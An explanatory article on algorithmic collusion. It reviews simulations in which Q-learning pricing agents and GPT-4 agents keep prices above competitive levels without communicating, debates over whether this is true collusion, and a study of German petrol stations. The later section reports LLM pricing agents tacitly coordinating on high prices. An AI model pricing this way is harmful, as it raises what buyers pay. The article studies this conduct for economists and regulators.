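# Algorithmic Collusion: Pricing Agents That Learn to Keep Prices High

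## How did pricing programs learn to keep prices high without communicating?

Algorithmic collusion is the possibility that competing sellers' pricing programs come to keep prices high although nobody told them to and they exchange no messages. These programs, called *pricing agents*, repeatedly set a seller's price without a person deciding each one. Airlines and hotels have used pricing software for decades. Older pricing agents follow rules that a person wrote, but newer ones can work out their own rules from experience, and economists worry that those rules might keep prices high.

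In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had self-taught pricing agents compete in a simulated market. The agents ended up with most of the extra profit that a cartel would have made. Automated pricing was already in use in real markets. Calvano and colleagues cite a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling Amazon items in which over a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015.

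### What economists count as collusion

The *competitive price*, which economists call the Bertrand–Nash equilibrium price, is the price at which no seller would gain by changing only its own price if the sellers competed just once. It can be above cost when products differ slightly, because some buyers will pay more for the one they prefer. The *monopoly price* is the price a single owner of all the firms would choose to maximise their joint profit. Any price above the competitive price is *supracompetitive*, whatever the cause.

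Sellers can reach prices above the competitive level by communicating and agreeing on them. This is *explicit collusion*, the main target of competition law. In *tacit collusion*, sellers keep prices high without communicating because each expects its rivals to punish a price cut. They follow a *reward-punishment strategy*, in which each seller keeps its price high while its rivals do so and lowers it after a rival's cut.

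High prices alone don't establish collusion, since the sellers might just be bad at pricing. Calvano and colleagues point to a 2008 experiment in which the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak had learning programs choose how much to produce. The programs held output down, which kept prices up, but they produced even less when they had no memory of past choices and no concern for future profit. A program without memory can't punish a rival for its past choices, so this looks more like a failure to learn than like collusion. A seller would presumably replace an agent that earns less than it could, but high prices sustained by mutual punishment can last because no seller gains by undercutting the others.

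### Two sellers, two prices

A small example shows how the punishment does its work. It comes from den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, who cut the 2020 market down to two sellers and two prices. A unit costs 1 to supply. Each seller charges either the competitive price, 1.4729, or the monopoly price, 1.9250, and earns the following profit per period:

| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
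|---|---|---|
| **Seller prices high** | 0.3375 | 0.1180 |
| **Seller prices low** | 0.3679 | 0.2229 |

If the sellers meet only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by pricing low, whatever the other does, so both price low and earn 0.2229, although each would have earned 0.3375 if both had priced high.

Now suppose the two sellers set prices repeatedly, and each prices high if their prices were equal last period and low if they differed. A seller that undercuts gains 0.3679 − 0.3375 = 0.0304 that period. In the next period both sellers price low, so the undercutter earns 0.2229 instead of 0.3375, a loss of 0.1146. Because the two low prices are equal, both sellers return to the high price the period after.

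Whether one bad period is enough depends on the *discount factor*, the weight between 0 and 1 that a seller puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. Undercutting fails to pay when

discount factor × 0.1146 > 0.0304,

that is, when the discount factor exceeds about 0.265. At 0.95, the value in the 2020 experiment, a seller would be giving up 0.109 for the sake of 0.030. The punishment is also credible, because a seller that kept its price high while the other went low would earn only 0.1180 that period.

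A harsher rule, *grim trigger*, sends both sellers to the low price forever after a single price cut. With only two prices available, it can sustain the high price if the discount factor is at least about 0.21. Having more prices to choose from makes cheating more tempting, because a seller can undercut its rival slightly instead of dropping all the way to the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.40 in the full fifteen-price market.

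Sellers can follow any of these rules without exchanging messages, because each seller only needs to see last period's prices. But both sellers must follow one that fits the other's, and it isn't obvious how they would do this without communicating, since "always price low" is also an equilibrium.

### How Q-learning works

The pricing agents of 2020 learned to keep prices high through *Q-learning*, a trial-and-error method that uses a table. Each row is a situation, here the pair of prices from last period, and each column is a price the agent could charge now. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run value of charging that price in that situation, which is this period's profit plus all later profits, discounted. With two sellers and two possible prices, the table has four rows and two columns. The agent starts with no model of demand or of its rival.

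Every period runs the same way.

1. The agent finds the row for last period's prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest value in that row. Sometimes it picks a price at random instead, which is *exploration*.
3. It records its profit and the new pair of prices.
4. It updates the one cell it just used, and no other.

The update is a weighted average:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + discount factor × highest value in the next row)

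The learning rate α sets how fast new experience displaces old.

Some numbers help. Calvano and colleagues filled the starting table as if the rival picked prices at random forever. In the two-price market, with a discount factor of 0.95, that gives every high-price cell a value of 4.555 and every low-price cell 5.908. So at the outset the low price looks better in every row. Suppose both sellers priced high last period and, through exploration, both price high again. With α = 0.15, the high-price cell becomes

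0.85 × 4.555 + 0.15 × (0.3375 + 0.95 × 5.908) = 4.764.

The high-price value has risen but is still well below 5.908, so the agent would still charge the low price except when exploring. If the same thing kept happening and nothing else in the table changed, the high-price value would overtake the low-price value in that row after 22 updates. If the rival charged the low price every time instead, the high-price value would level off near 5.73 and never overtake the low-price value.

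An agent's table can come to favor the high price only if the other agent also prices high often enough. Den Boer and colleagues explain that both tables have to switch to favoring the high price at about the same time, because an agent that switches alone gets undercut and switches back. This is one reason the learning is so slow.

Agents explore less as a session goes on. The chance that an agent picks a random price in period *t* is e^(−β*t*), so a smaller β means exploration fades more slowly. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, β was 0.000004, so an agent still picked at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2 percent of the time after a million. This fading helps produce the collusive result, because a rival that picks at random doesn't respond to anything, and there is no point rewarding or punishing it. A reward-punishment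 strategy can become profitable only once the rival's price depends on what happened before. Den Boer and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that no collusive equilibrium exists while exploration is heavy enough.

### The 2020 experiment

The full experiment had two sellers with identical costs and products of equal quality. Each agent chose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, and its memory reached back one period. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 cells per table. Buyers followed a logit demand model, a standard one in empirical work on pricing, in which each buyer takes one of the two products or neither. Seller 1's share of the potential buyers was

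q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

where the 1 at the end stands for buying nothing. A seller that raises its price loses some buyers to the rival and some to staying at home, but never all of them at once.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of 100 learning rates and 100 speeds at which exploration faded. A session ended when neither agent's best price in any of the 225 situations had changed for 100,000 periods in a row, which happened in nearly all sessions.

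To measure the outcome they used the *profit gain*:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain measures where sellers' profits fall between the competitive level (0 percent) and the monopoly level (100 percent). It was between 70 and 90 percent across the whole grid of α and β values. In the representative setting (α = 0.15, β = 0.000004), it averaged 85 percent. Each seller earned roughly 0.320 per period, compared with 0.223 under competition and 0.3375 under monopoly.

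The averages combine sessions that ended in different pricing patterns. In only 28 percent of the representative sessions did both agents settle on the same constant price. In another 37 percent, each agent held a constant price but the two prices differed. The remaining sessions ended in price cycles, mostly of two periods. Which pattern emerged depended on chance events in each pair's history.

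Calvano and colleagues checked whether either agent could have earned more by changing its strategy. Because they could inspect the agents' final tables, they were able to compute the best possible reply to each agent's final strategy and compare it with what the other agent did. In about half of the representative sessions (50.5 percent), both agents were playing a best reply to each other in the situations that actually arose, which is a Nash equilibrium. In the rest, they came close. Over all sessions, the average shortfall was 0.2 percent of the attainable payoff, often because the ideal price fell between two steps of the grid. In situations that never arose in normal play, the average shortfall was larger, at just under 2 percent.

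### Agents without memory or foresight

If punishment keeps prices high, agents that can't punish or don't weigh future losses should price competitively. Calvano and colleagues tested both predictions.

Lowering the discount factor reduced the profit gain smoothly, from over 80 percent to 16 percent at a discount factor of 0.35. The 16 percent figure overstates the effect, because the exact competitive price was not on the grid, and rounding up to the next available price produces a gain of about 12 percent by itself. Below 0.35 the gain rose slightly again, which theory does not predict. One proposed explanation is that a lower discount factor also speeds up updating, which disrupts learning while the programs are still exploring a lot.

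Taking away the agents' memory gave a similar result. Calvano and colleagues report in their online appendix that memoryless agents had an average profit gain of 18.5 percent, slightly above the competitive level. Waltman and Kaymak's programs had failed these controls. Calvano and colleagues' agents passed them, which makes it hard to attribute their 85 percent gain to clumsy learning alone.

### Forcing a price cut

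The most direct test was to make one agent cheat. Calvano and colleagues waited until a session had settled, then overrode one agent for a single period and cut its price to the level that would earn the most in that period. They then let it return to its learned strategy. They did not override the rival's agent at any point.

In the period after the forced cut, the rival's agent cut its price too. Both prices then rose gradually, usually recovering within five to seven periods. In sessions that had settled at 1.78, the most common shared price, the rival's agent cut its price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54, whether the forced cut had been small (to 1.74) or large (to 1.43). The forced cut lowered the discounted profit of the agent that made it by 3 to 4 percent. According to the main text, over 95 percent of the forced cuts were unprofitable; the appendix gives 93.6 percent for the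 representative setting.

After a small forced price cut, both agents lowered their prices below the level of that cut before raising them again. Punishment would explain this further drop better than a simple drift back to the usual prices would. Den Boer and colleagues dispute this inference because non-collusive strategies can produce the same price pattern.

The agents never learned grim trigger, the textbook favourite, probably because of exploration. Random choices during learning kept producing accidental price cuts, and a pair of agents that never raised prices again after a cut would have spent most of its time at low prices. The agents instead learned a limited punishment followed by a return to their usual prices, which resembles the equal-or-different rule of the two-price example but is more gradual. In 92 percent of sessions, they returned to those prices from all 225 possible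 starting points.

### Harder markets

Collusion was harder with more sellers, as expected. The profit gain fell from 85 percent with two sellers to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. Part of the fall comes from learning rather than incentives, because the table grows from 3,375 cells to around 50,000 and then over 750,000, and the programs visit each cell far less often. When Calvano and colleagues made exploration fade more slowly for three sellers, and lowered the learning rate to match, the gain rose back to 75 percent.

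Calvano and colleagues repeated the forced price cut in each variant of the market, and the two measures are worth reading side by side.

| Market | Profit gain | Forced cuts that did not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Two sellers, representative setting | 85% | 94% |
| Three sellers | 64% | 88% |
| Four sellers | 56% | 90% |
| One seller with a much better product | 71% | 89% |
| Large random swings in demand | 70% | 84% |
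| A third seller entering and leaving at random | 58% | 43% |

The last row is an exception. When a third seller came and went, staying for 1,000 periods on average, the agents still captured more than half of the available gain, even though most price cuts would have been profitable. By the economists' own standard, punishment either didn't support those high prices or wasn't strong enough. The result held up well elsewhere. The profit gain stayed above 77 percent with perfectly interchangeable products, and was still 70 percent with 100 possible prices instead of 15.

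To test what the agents had learned, Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with new partners and switched exploration off. The profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent. Each agent had learned a routine that worked with one particular partner, rather than a general skill of colluding. The new pairs did adapt, in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but their profit gain ended somewhat below the old level.

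Later work tested other market structures. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2021) had sellers take turns setting prices. His Q-learning agents again reached collusive equilibria when they had few prices to choose from. As the set of prices grew, they increasingly ended up in asymmetric price cycles, still above the competitive level. According to the survey of earlier work in Ye (2025), *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Gonzalo Ballestero also found collusion when sellers took turns and their costs changed at random.

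In Ye's own experiment, the agents saw current demand before they set prices. This should make collusion harder, because undercutting wins the most sales in a boom. Patient agents (discount factor 0.96) still charged more in booms than in slumps in 79 percent of sessions, and in those sessions they earned 72 percent of the best collusive profit. At a discount factor of 0.66, the most common pattern, seen in 60 percent of sessions, was lower prices in booms, averaging 0.77 against 1.44 in slumps, as if high prices in booms had become too easy to undercut. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner had predicted this pattern for human firms in 1986. Profits in those sessions were only a third of the best collusive profit.

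Ye also ran a version of the forced price cut on the patient agents, choosing the cut with the best payoff in each situation. About half of those cuts were unprofitable. Ye considers that enough to sustain the high prices, but it is much weaker support than the 94 percent in the simpler market. In many situations, an agent could have gained by undercutting but didn't.

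## Is what the programs learn really collusion?

The most detailed case against calling it collusion comes from den Boer and colleagues. In a working paper of December 2022, they concluded that Q-learning gave no reason for alarm and that nobody had shown it to collude systematically. In the version published in *Management Science* in 2026, they accept that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, but argue that it does so too slowly to make a difference to a firm's profits. They also argue that the two sellers' programs have to match so closely that the sellers would probably need a cartel agreement to set them up. The simulations and calculations described here come from the 2022 paper.

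### Too slow to matter?

The agents of 2020 needed between 400,000 and several million periods to settle. Den Boer and colleagues calculated that, at a discount factor of 0.95, profits after period 165 make up less than 0.1 percent of a seller's total discounted profit. During those 165 periods, the agents pick nearly all their prices at random. A seller with this discount factor would have no reason to care about collusive profits that arrive so late.

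But the figure of 165 depends on the discount factor, and 0.95 is very low for prices that change often. For daily pricing, den Boer and colleagues note, 0.9999 would match an annual interest rate of 3.7 percent. Profits then matter for about 84,500 periods, still well short of 400,000. Raising the discount factor further would lengthen this horizon, but in the two-price game the share of runs that end in a collusive equilibrium falls toward zero as the discount factor approaches 1. Speeding up learning also makes collusion less common. When den Boer and colleagues made exploration fade ten times faster, the share of collusive runs fell from 46 to 16 percent, and at a hundred times faster it was 1 percent.

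Calvano and colleagues anticipated this problem and offered two replies. One is that profits rise long before the agents settle. They compared the agents' profits with what the same agents would have earned by charging the competitive price whenever they weren't exploring. The agents began earning more than that early on, though only modestly at first. They can't have done so by period 165, however, when they were still choosing prices at random more than 99 percent of the time.

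Their other reply is that firms could train agents in a simulator before using them. This was the reason for the rematching test, in which trained agents lost most of their profit gain with new partners but relearned quickly, and switching exploration back on restored the gain to its original level. Den Boer and colleagues answer that even the shorter relearning runs far past period 165, and that a seller can't learn from a simulator what its real customers will pay.

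How long this takes depends on how often prices change. 400,000 periods last about 46 years if prices change every hour and about nine months if they change every minute. Periods can't be arbitrarily short, because buyers need time to react to a price before an agent can learn from its profit.

Agents with better learning methods can reach high prices sooner. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, replaced the table with neural networks, so that each experience also changes the agent's estimates for nearby prices. His agents maximised average profit, with no discount factor. Some pairs reached high prices backed by punishment within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly pricing. The results were much weaker than in 2020. The average profit gain was about 30 percent, and only 36 percent of forced one-period price cuts were unprofitable. Frick also mentions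 another modern method, proximal policy optimisation, which passed an 80 percent profit gain in around 5,000 periods. Those agents priced high whatever the rival did, so they weren't colluding in the economists' sense.

### Does the price pattern prove punishment?

With two prices there are 256 possible pairs of strategies, few enough to check every one. With fifteen prices, the number of pairs has 530 digits. Den Boer and colleagues simulated the two-price game 1,000 times. In 41 percent of runs, the sellers reached the collusive equilibrium in which both follow the equal-or-different rule, pricing high only after equal prices. In another 2.4 percent they reached grim trigger, and in 3.6 percent they always priced low. The remaining 53 percent or so weren't in equilibrium. Yet both sellers were charging the high price about 75 percent of the time, so a good part of the high pricing happened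 without a collusive equilibrium.

Calvano and colleagues' main evidence for punishment was that when one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival matched the cut before both prices recovered. Den Boer and colleagues constructed a pair of strategies that produces the same pattern without being collusive.

| Last period's prices | A now charges | B now charges |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | High |
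| A low, B high | Low | Low |
| A high, B low | High | High |
| Both low | High | High |

If both prices start high and A is forced to cut its price, both sellers price low in the next period and return to the high price in the period after that. The equal-or-different rule would produce the same prices after the same cut, so the cut is just as unprofitable for A.

But A never punishes B. If B priced low in every period, A would keep charging the high price, and B would earn 0.3679 per period instead of 0.3375. The high price persists only because B does not switch to this more profitable strategy.

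The example shows that the inference can fail, though it is unlikely to describe most of the 2020 sessions. In the example, a forced price cut by B would go unpunished and be profitable. If most pairs had been like this, about half of all forced cuts should have been profitable, since the result would depend on which agent the researchers picked. By the count in Calvano and colleagues' main text, fewer than 5 percent were. Den Boer and colleagues themselves say that many of the fifteen-price outcomes may still be collusive.

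In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) studied the question in the fifteen-price market. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents, switched learning off and first repeated the forced price cut. The cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, similar to the 2020 result. They then computed the best complete plan against each agent's partner, allowing the deviating seller to keep adjusting its price instead of cutting once and returning to its old strategy. That plan raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Both agents were already playing a best reply in only one pair.

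This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 finding that about half the pairs were in equilibrium along their usual path and the rest came close. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check tested only a single price change followed by a return to the learned strategy. That is their interpretation of the procedure, and if the check instead used the best complete reply, it should have found the same gains. Training explains some of the difference. Most of their pairs stopped after two million periods whether or not they had settled, and in five pairs trained to the original stopping rule the average gain was 10.4 percent.

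They also forced one agent to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 94 percent of pairs the rival cut its own price, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average, and then both returned to their usual prices. The economists Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin had already found the same reaction. It is odd, because the forced increase made collusion more profitable, but it doesn't rule out punishment, since a collusive rule may respond to any departure from the usual prices.

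Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found stronger evidence against collusion when they matched each agent with a grim-trigger opponent, which would have kept its price high for as long as the agent did. Within four periods, 77 percent of the agents undercut the opponent and permanently lost the high price. Agents that had learned to weigh punishment in general should have done better. These agents had learned how to return to the prices they shared with one partner, and once exploration faded they never tried the longer deviations that would have been profitable.

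One result from 2020 still supports Calvano and colleagues. Without memory, the agents lost most of their profit gain, so memory must help keep prices high, even if it deters only the simplest kind of cheating.

### A menu of mostly high prices

The agents of 2020 chose among prices from 1.43 to 1.97, mostly above the competitive price of 1.47. Two sellers picking at random from these prices, which average 1.70, would each earn 0.280 per period, against 0.223 under competition. That is a profit gain of about 50 percent without any learning. When Den Boer and colleagues instead spread the fifteen prices evenly around the competitive price, starting just above cost, sellers pricing at random earned 0.172, or 22 percent less than under competition.

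If only the first 165 periods count, and the agents price at random during them, then the menu of prices accounts for any profit above the competitive level. To build that menu, the programmer has to know the competitive and monopoly prices, which the sellers supposedly don't know. The programmer needs similar knowledge to fill in the starting table, because its values come from the seller's profit at every pair of prices.

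The menu of prices doesn't explain the agents' final profits, however. Calvano and colleagues extended the menu downward until the lowest price was just below cost, and the final profit gain stayed above 60 percent. With other starting tables, the gain stayed well above 70 percent.

### Two copies of one program

In the 2020 experiment, both sellers ran the same program with the same settings, the same menu and the same starting table, and started it at the same moment. Den Boer and colleagues doubt that rival firms would independently arrive at this setup. They expect that somewhat different learning and exploration rates would not change the outcome much. More fundamentally, they object that a seller facing a Q-learning rival may do better with another program.

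The alternative was Exp3, a standard method that keeps a running score for each price and charges high-scoring prices more often. It does not use the rival's price from the last period. Switching to Exp3 gained the seller nothing at a discount factor of 0.95 but a lot at 0.9999. The table gives the seller's profit gain at 0.9999, counting discounted profit from the first period onward instead of profit after the agents have settled.

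| | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller uses Q-learning** | 49% | 26% |
| **Seller uses Exp3** | 62% | 37% |

Choosing a program is another prisoner's dilemma. Each seller earns more by choosing Exp3, whatever program its rival uses, but both earn less when both choose it than when neither does.

Exp3 beat a Q-learning agent that was still in the middle of its training, which weakens the comparison. When the comparison ended, after about 84,500 periods, the Q-learning agent was choosing at random about 71 percent of the time. The result shows that slow learning reduces an agent's profit, but not how Exp3 would fare against the routine a pair of agents settles into.

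A later paper, *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), proves that Q-learning can converge to Pavlov, another name for the equal-or-different rule. Identical programs can therefore learn a collusive equilibrium in principle. But the proof concerns self-play, in which a program learns against itself, and den Boer and colleagues consider that condition unrealistic.

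They think collusion between different programs is possible. To be convincing, they say, a program would need one part that learns to collude, another that competes, and a way to tell which suits the current rival. Two of them have helped design programs along these lines. They would also want to see such a program work with random demand, without inside knowledge of that demand, and without a synchronised start.

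### High prices from incomplete learning

Ordinary Q-learning updates its estimate only for the price the agent actually charged. The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied agents that also work out what they would have earned at the prices they didn't choose. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria report in their 2025 survey, *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, that the ordinary learners could reach high prices even where collusion wasn't feasible. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that prices fell to the competitive level when agents that cared only about current profit updated all their estimates.

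The two-price market shows why. Suppose an agent has no memory and gives no weight to future profit. It last tried the low price when its rival was also pricing low, so it values that price at 0.2229. Now both sellers are pricing high, and it values the high price at 0.3375. It will stay with the high price, although the low one would earn 0.3679. An agent that also evaluated the price it hadn't chosen would correct the mistake at once, but it would need some model of demand, which a real seller may not have.

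Prices stay high only if both agents make this mistake together. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain how that can happen, using Q-learning agents without memory in a range of prisoner's dilemmas. The agents learned to defect when cooperation was worth little, but cooperated in irregular cycles when it was worth more. From time to time cooperation came to look worse than defection, and the agents switched. Once both were defecting, each agent's estimate of the value of defecting fell almost immediately, and they went back to cooperating. Their errors move together because they learn from the same joint outcomes. This can't be retaliation, because an agent without memory has no record of what its rival did.

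It is uncertain how far this carries over to richer markets. In the fifteen-price market, memoryless agents stayed close to the competitive level. In simulated financial markets, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that trading programs sustained collusive profits through strategies triggered by price movements under some conditions, and through a learning bias they call over-pruning under others.

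Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, show when one kind of incomplete learning leads to high prices. Their sellers estimate demand from noisy sales data, and some ignore rivals' prices when they do. If every seller ignores them and exploration fades too quickly, prices can settle almost anywhere, including near the monopoly level. If the sellers keep exploring at a steady rate, prices converge to the competitive level. Sellers that account for rivals' prices earn strictly more than those that don't, so every seller has a reason to start doing so. Once they all do, the market is competitive.

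Ignoring rivals is therefore unlikely to keep prices high for long. The result doesn't extend to tacit collusion in general, because Wu and Zeevi's sellers set each price to maximise revenue in that period alone. They don't consider future profit, so a threat of punishment could not influence them.

### High prices without threats

Incomplete learning still fits the usual view that high prices come either from threats or from sellers failing to optimise. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, 2024) proves that there is another possibility. The argument uses *regret*, which is the profit a seller would have made by always charging the price that was best in hindsight, given the prices its rival actually charged, minus the profit it did make. A *no-regret* program's average regret per period shrinks to zero over time, whatever the rival does, which sounds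 like competitive behaviour.

Suppose one seller commits to a no-regret program, and a rival then enters the market knowing this. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that the entrant can earn a fixed fraction of monopoly revenue with a *non-responsive* strategy, one that doesn't depend on the other seller's prices. Such a strategy can't contain a threat, because nothing the other seller does will change it.

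In a simplified example, a unit costs nothing to supply, one buyer will pay up to 1, and the lower price wins the sale, so the competitive price is zero. The entrant randomly charges 0.49 or 1, each half the time. The other seller could price just under 0.49 and always make the sale, earning about 0.49 per period, or price just under 1 and make the sale half the time, earning about 0.50. A no-regret program will therefore learn to charge almost 1. The entrant then makes the sale only when it charges 0.49, earning about 0.245 per period on average. Both sellers earn far more than they would under competition, and the buyer pays about 0.75 on average.

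The full result needs a stronger property called *no swap regret*, which means that the seller also couldn't have gained, on average, by going back and replacing every use of one price with some other price. If the established seller runs a program with this property, the entrant has a non-responsive strategy that puts the two in a Nash equilibrium, where neither would gain by changing its program. Prices remain supracompetitive, which here means at least some fixed fraction of the monopoly price. The theorem assumes that one seller commits first and the other optimises against it, so it doesn't show that two sellers learning side by side would reach this outcome.

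This equilibrium is an awkward case for a definition of collusion based on punishment. Both sellers are optimising and neither deters the other with threats, yet buyers pay well above the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues suggested that authorities could obtain pricing programs and test them in a simulated market, but a test that looked only for retaliation would clear both sellers.

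## Do real sellers and language models show the same effect?

In a simulation, researchers can inspect the agents' tables and force a price cut. In a real market, they usually can't even tell which sellers use pricing agents. The most detailed attempt to get around this problem is a study of petrol stations.

### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Germany makes stations' prices public, so the economists had detailed data, and each station could easily watch its rivals. But no public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the economists had to infer it from changes in how each station set its prices.

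Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team tracked how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly its prices reacted to crude oil shocks and to local weather. For each of the four measures, they found the week when the station's behaviour changed most sharply, known as a structural break. They counted a station as an adopter if breaks in at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations qualified. Most breaks came in the summer of 2017, around the time the vendors were promoting the software.

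A second problem is that stations choose whether to adopt the software. If stations with rising margins are more likely to adopt it, a simple comparison will overstate its effect by including a rise that would have happened anyway. The economists therefore looked for something that affects whether a station adopts but has no other effect on its margin. They chose the brand headquarters' decision to adopt, because headquarters might help its stations pay for the software. They couldn't observe that decision either, so they used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy. This works only if the brand didn't make another change at the same time that also raised margins.

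Clark and Ershov estimate that adopting pricing software raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail price and its costs, by roughly 15 percent on average. The published article reports an increase only for stations that had local competitors. Software can also raise profits without weakening competition, for instance by predicting demand better, but better predictions should help stations without rivals too.

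The comparison within small markets is stronger evidence. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted algorithmic pricing. Clark and Ershov report that margins in those markets rose by almost 40 percent compared with markets where no station adopted, about as much as other economists have estimated for coordination between petrol retailers. The percentage rise in pump prices would be much smaller, since most of the price covers fuel and tax. The estimates have changed since a 2020 working paper, in which Assad and her co-authors found an increase in margins of 9 percent for stations with rivals and 28 percent for pairs in which both adopted. That paper also found no change in pairs where only one station adopted.

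Once every station in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing, a station also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but not more likely to follow a price increase. This pattern is consistent with punishment, but a simple rule to match any lower price, which a person could have written, would also produce it.

The economists never saw the software, so they can't tell these possibilities apart. They also don't know whether neighbouring stations bought the same program, in which case the supplier might have coordinated them, as plaintiffs allege in lawsuits over shared pricing software. Some of the "adopters" may have changed their pricing for other reasons. The study gives good evidence that something around the time of adoption weakened competition, but it can't show that the programs learned to collude.

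### Faster sellers and higher prices

Pricing software can raise prices without collusion if some sellers reprice faster than others. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied online retailers and found that some could change prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. The slowest large retailers updated prices about once a week, and the fastest several times an hour. In their model, simple pricing algorithms raise prices even though the sellers are competing.

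*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) explains why a slow seller with a faster rival charges more than the competitive price. The slow seller knows the rival will undercut any price it posts, so cutting its price would win few customers. It accepts losing some sales and keeps its price high. The fast seller then prices a little below it, but still above the competitive level.

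The two-seller market from the 2020 experiment gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose a slow seller must post its price first, and a fast seller's software always replies with the price that earns it the most that period. The slow seller does best by charging about 1.64, and the fast seller replies with about 1.54, both above the competitive price of 1.47. The slow seller earns about 0.237 per period and the fast one 0.294, compared with 0.223 each when they set prices at the same time. Neither seller punishes the other, and the fast seller's software doesn't factor in future profit.

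A difference in speed doesn't explain the German results well. One fast seller should be enough to raise prices, but margins in the small petrol markets didn't rise until every station had adopted pricing software. But Brown and MacKay's broader point still applies. Programs that react to rivals' prices by a fixed rule can soften competition, and the petrol stations may have been using them.

Evidence from other markets is less direct. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that the economist Leon Musolff found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, who found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. Markups could also grow because costs fell or products improved, so this finding alone is weak evidence of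 collusion.

### Pricing agents that read and write

The petrol software predates modern large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM pricing agent reads written instructions and a record of the market, then sets a price. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have started using generative AI for pricing. These uses are too recent for a study like the German one, so the evidence on LLM agents comes from simulated markets.

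Fish and colleagues used the two-seller market from the 2020 study but replaced the Q-learning agents with GPT-4, the best of five models at finding the monopoly price when it had no competitor. Each agent received its own costs and up to 100 periods of past prices, along with its own sales and profits. It also wrote notes to use in the next period. It wasn't told the demand formula or that its rival was a program, and the two agents couldn't exchange messages.

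The economists tested two prompts (the written instructions given to an agent), running 21 sessions of 300 periods with each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. The first also told it not to "take actions which undermine profitability", while the second said that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more units sold.

Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The first led to higher prices than the second, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level. With the second, prices averaged 1.69 and the profit gain was about 55 percent. The agents needed no training in this market, so the objection that Q-learning takes too long doesn't apply to them. If the agents changed prices once an hour, 300 periods would take less than two weeks.

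In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test of the first prompt with GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Prices averaged 1.79, still well above the competitive level. The average profit gain was about 43 percent, lower than GPT-4's with the same prompt.

### Did the agents fear a price war?

The agents' notes sometimes mentioned price wars, nearly always as something to avoid. A model's stated reasons may have little to do with what it does, so Fish and colleagues restarted the sessions from an early period with altered notes. They replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it set a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 9 percent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. They erased the other notes both times, so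 the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

This shows that a written worry about price wars can raise prices, but not that the agents would have punished a price cut. To check for punishment, the economists estimated how each agent's price followed its rival's. With the first prompt, a 10-cent cut by one agent was followed by a cut of about 1 cent by its rival in the next period, and the effect then faded.

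That is a weak punishment. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and one cuts its price to 1.61 for a single period. It gains about 0.037. If the rival responded at the estimated average rate, the seller would later lose only about 0.020, so the cut would be profitable. The agents may react more strongly to a large cut than to the ordinary price changes behind this estimate. Still, the high prices may have depended more on the agents' reluctance to undercut than on a real threat of punishment.

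The wording of the prompt mattered even more in auctions. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid for an item worth the same to both, with the winner paying its own bid. Competition should push both bids up to the item's full value and leave no profit. Agents reminded that lower bids mean higher profits earned 11.5 percent of the item's value on average, while agents reminded that higher bids win more often earned 0.6 percent. If both agents had bid near zero and split the wins evenly, each would have earned about 50 percent.

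### Unequal patience and information

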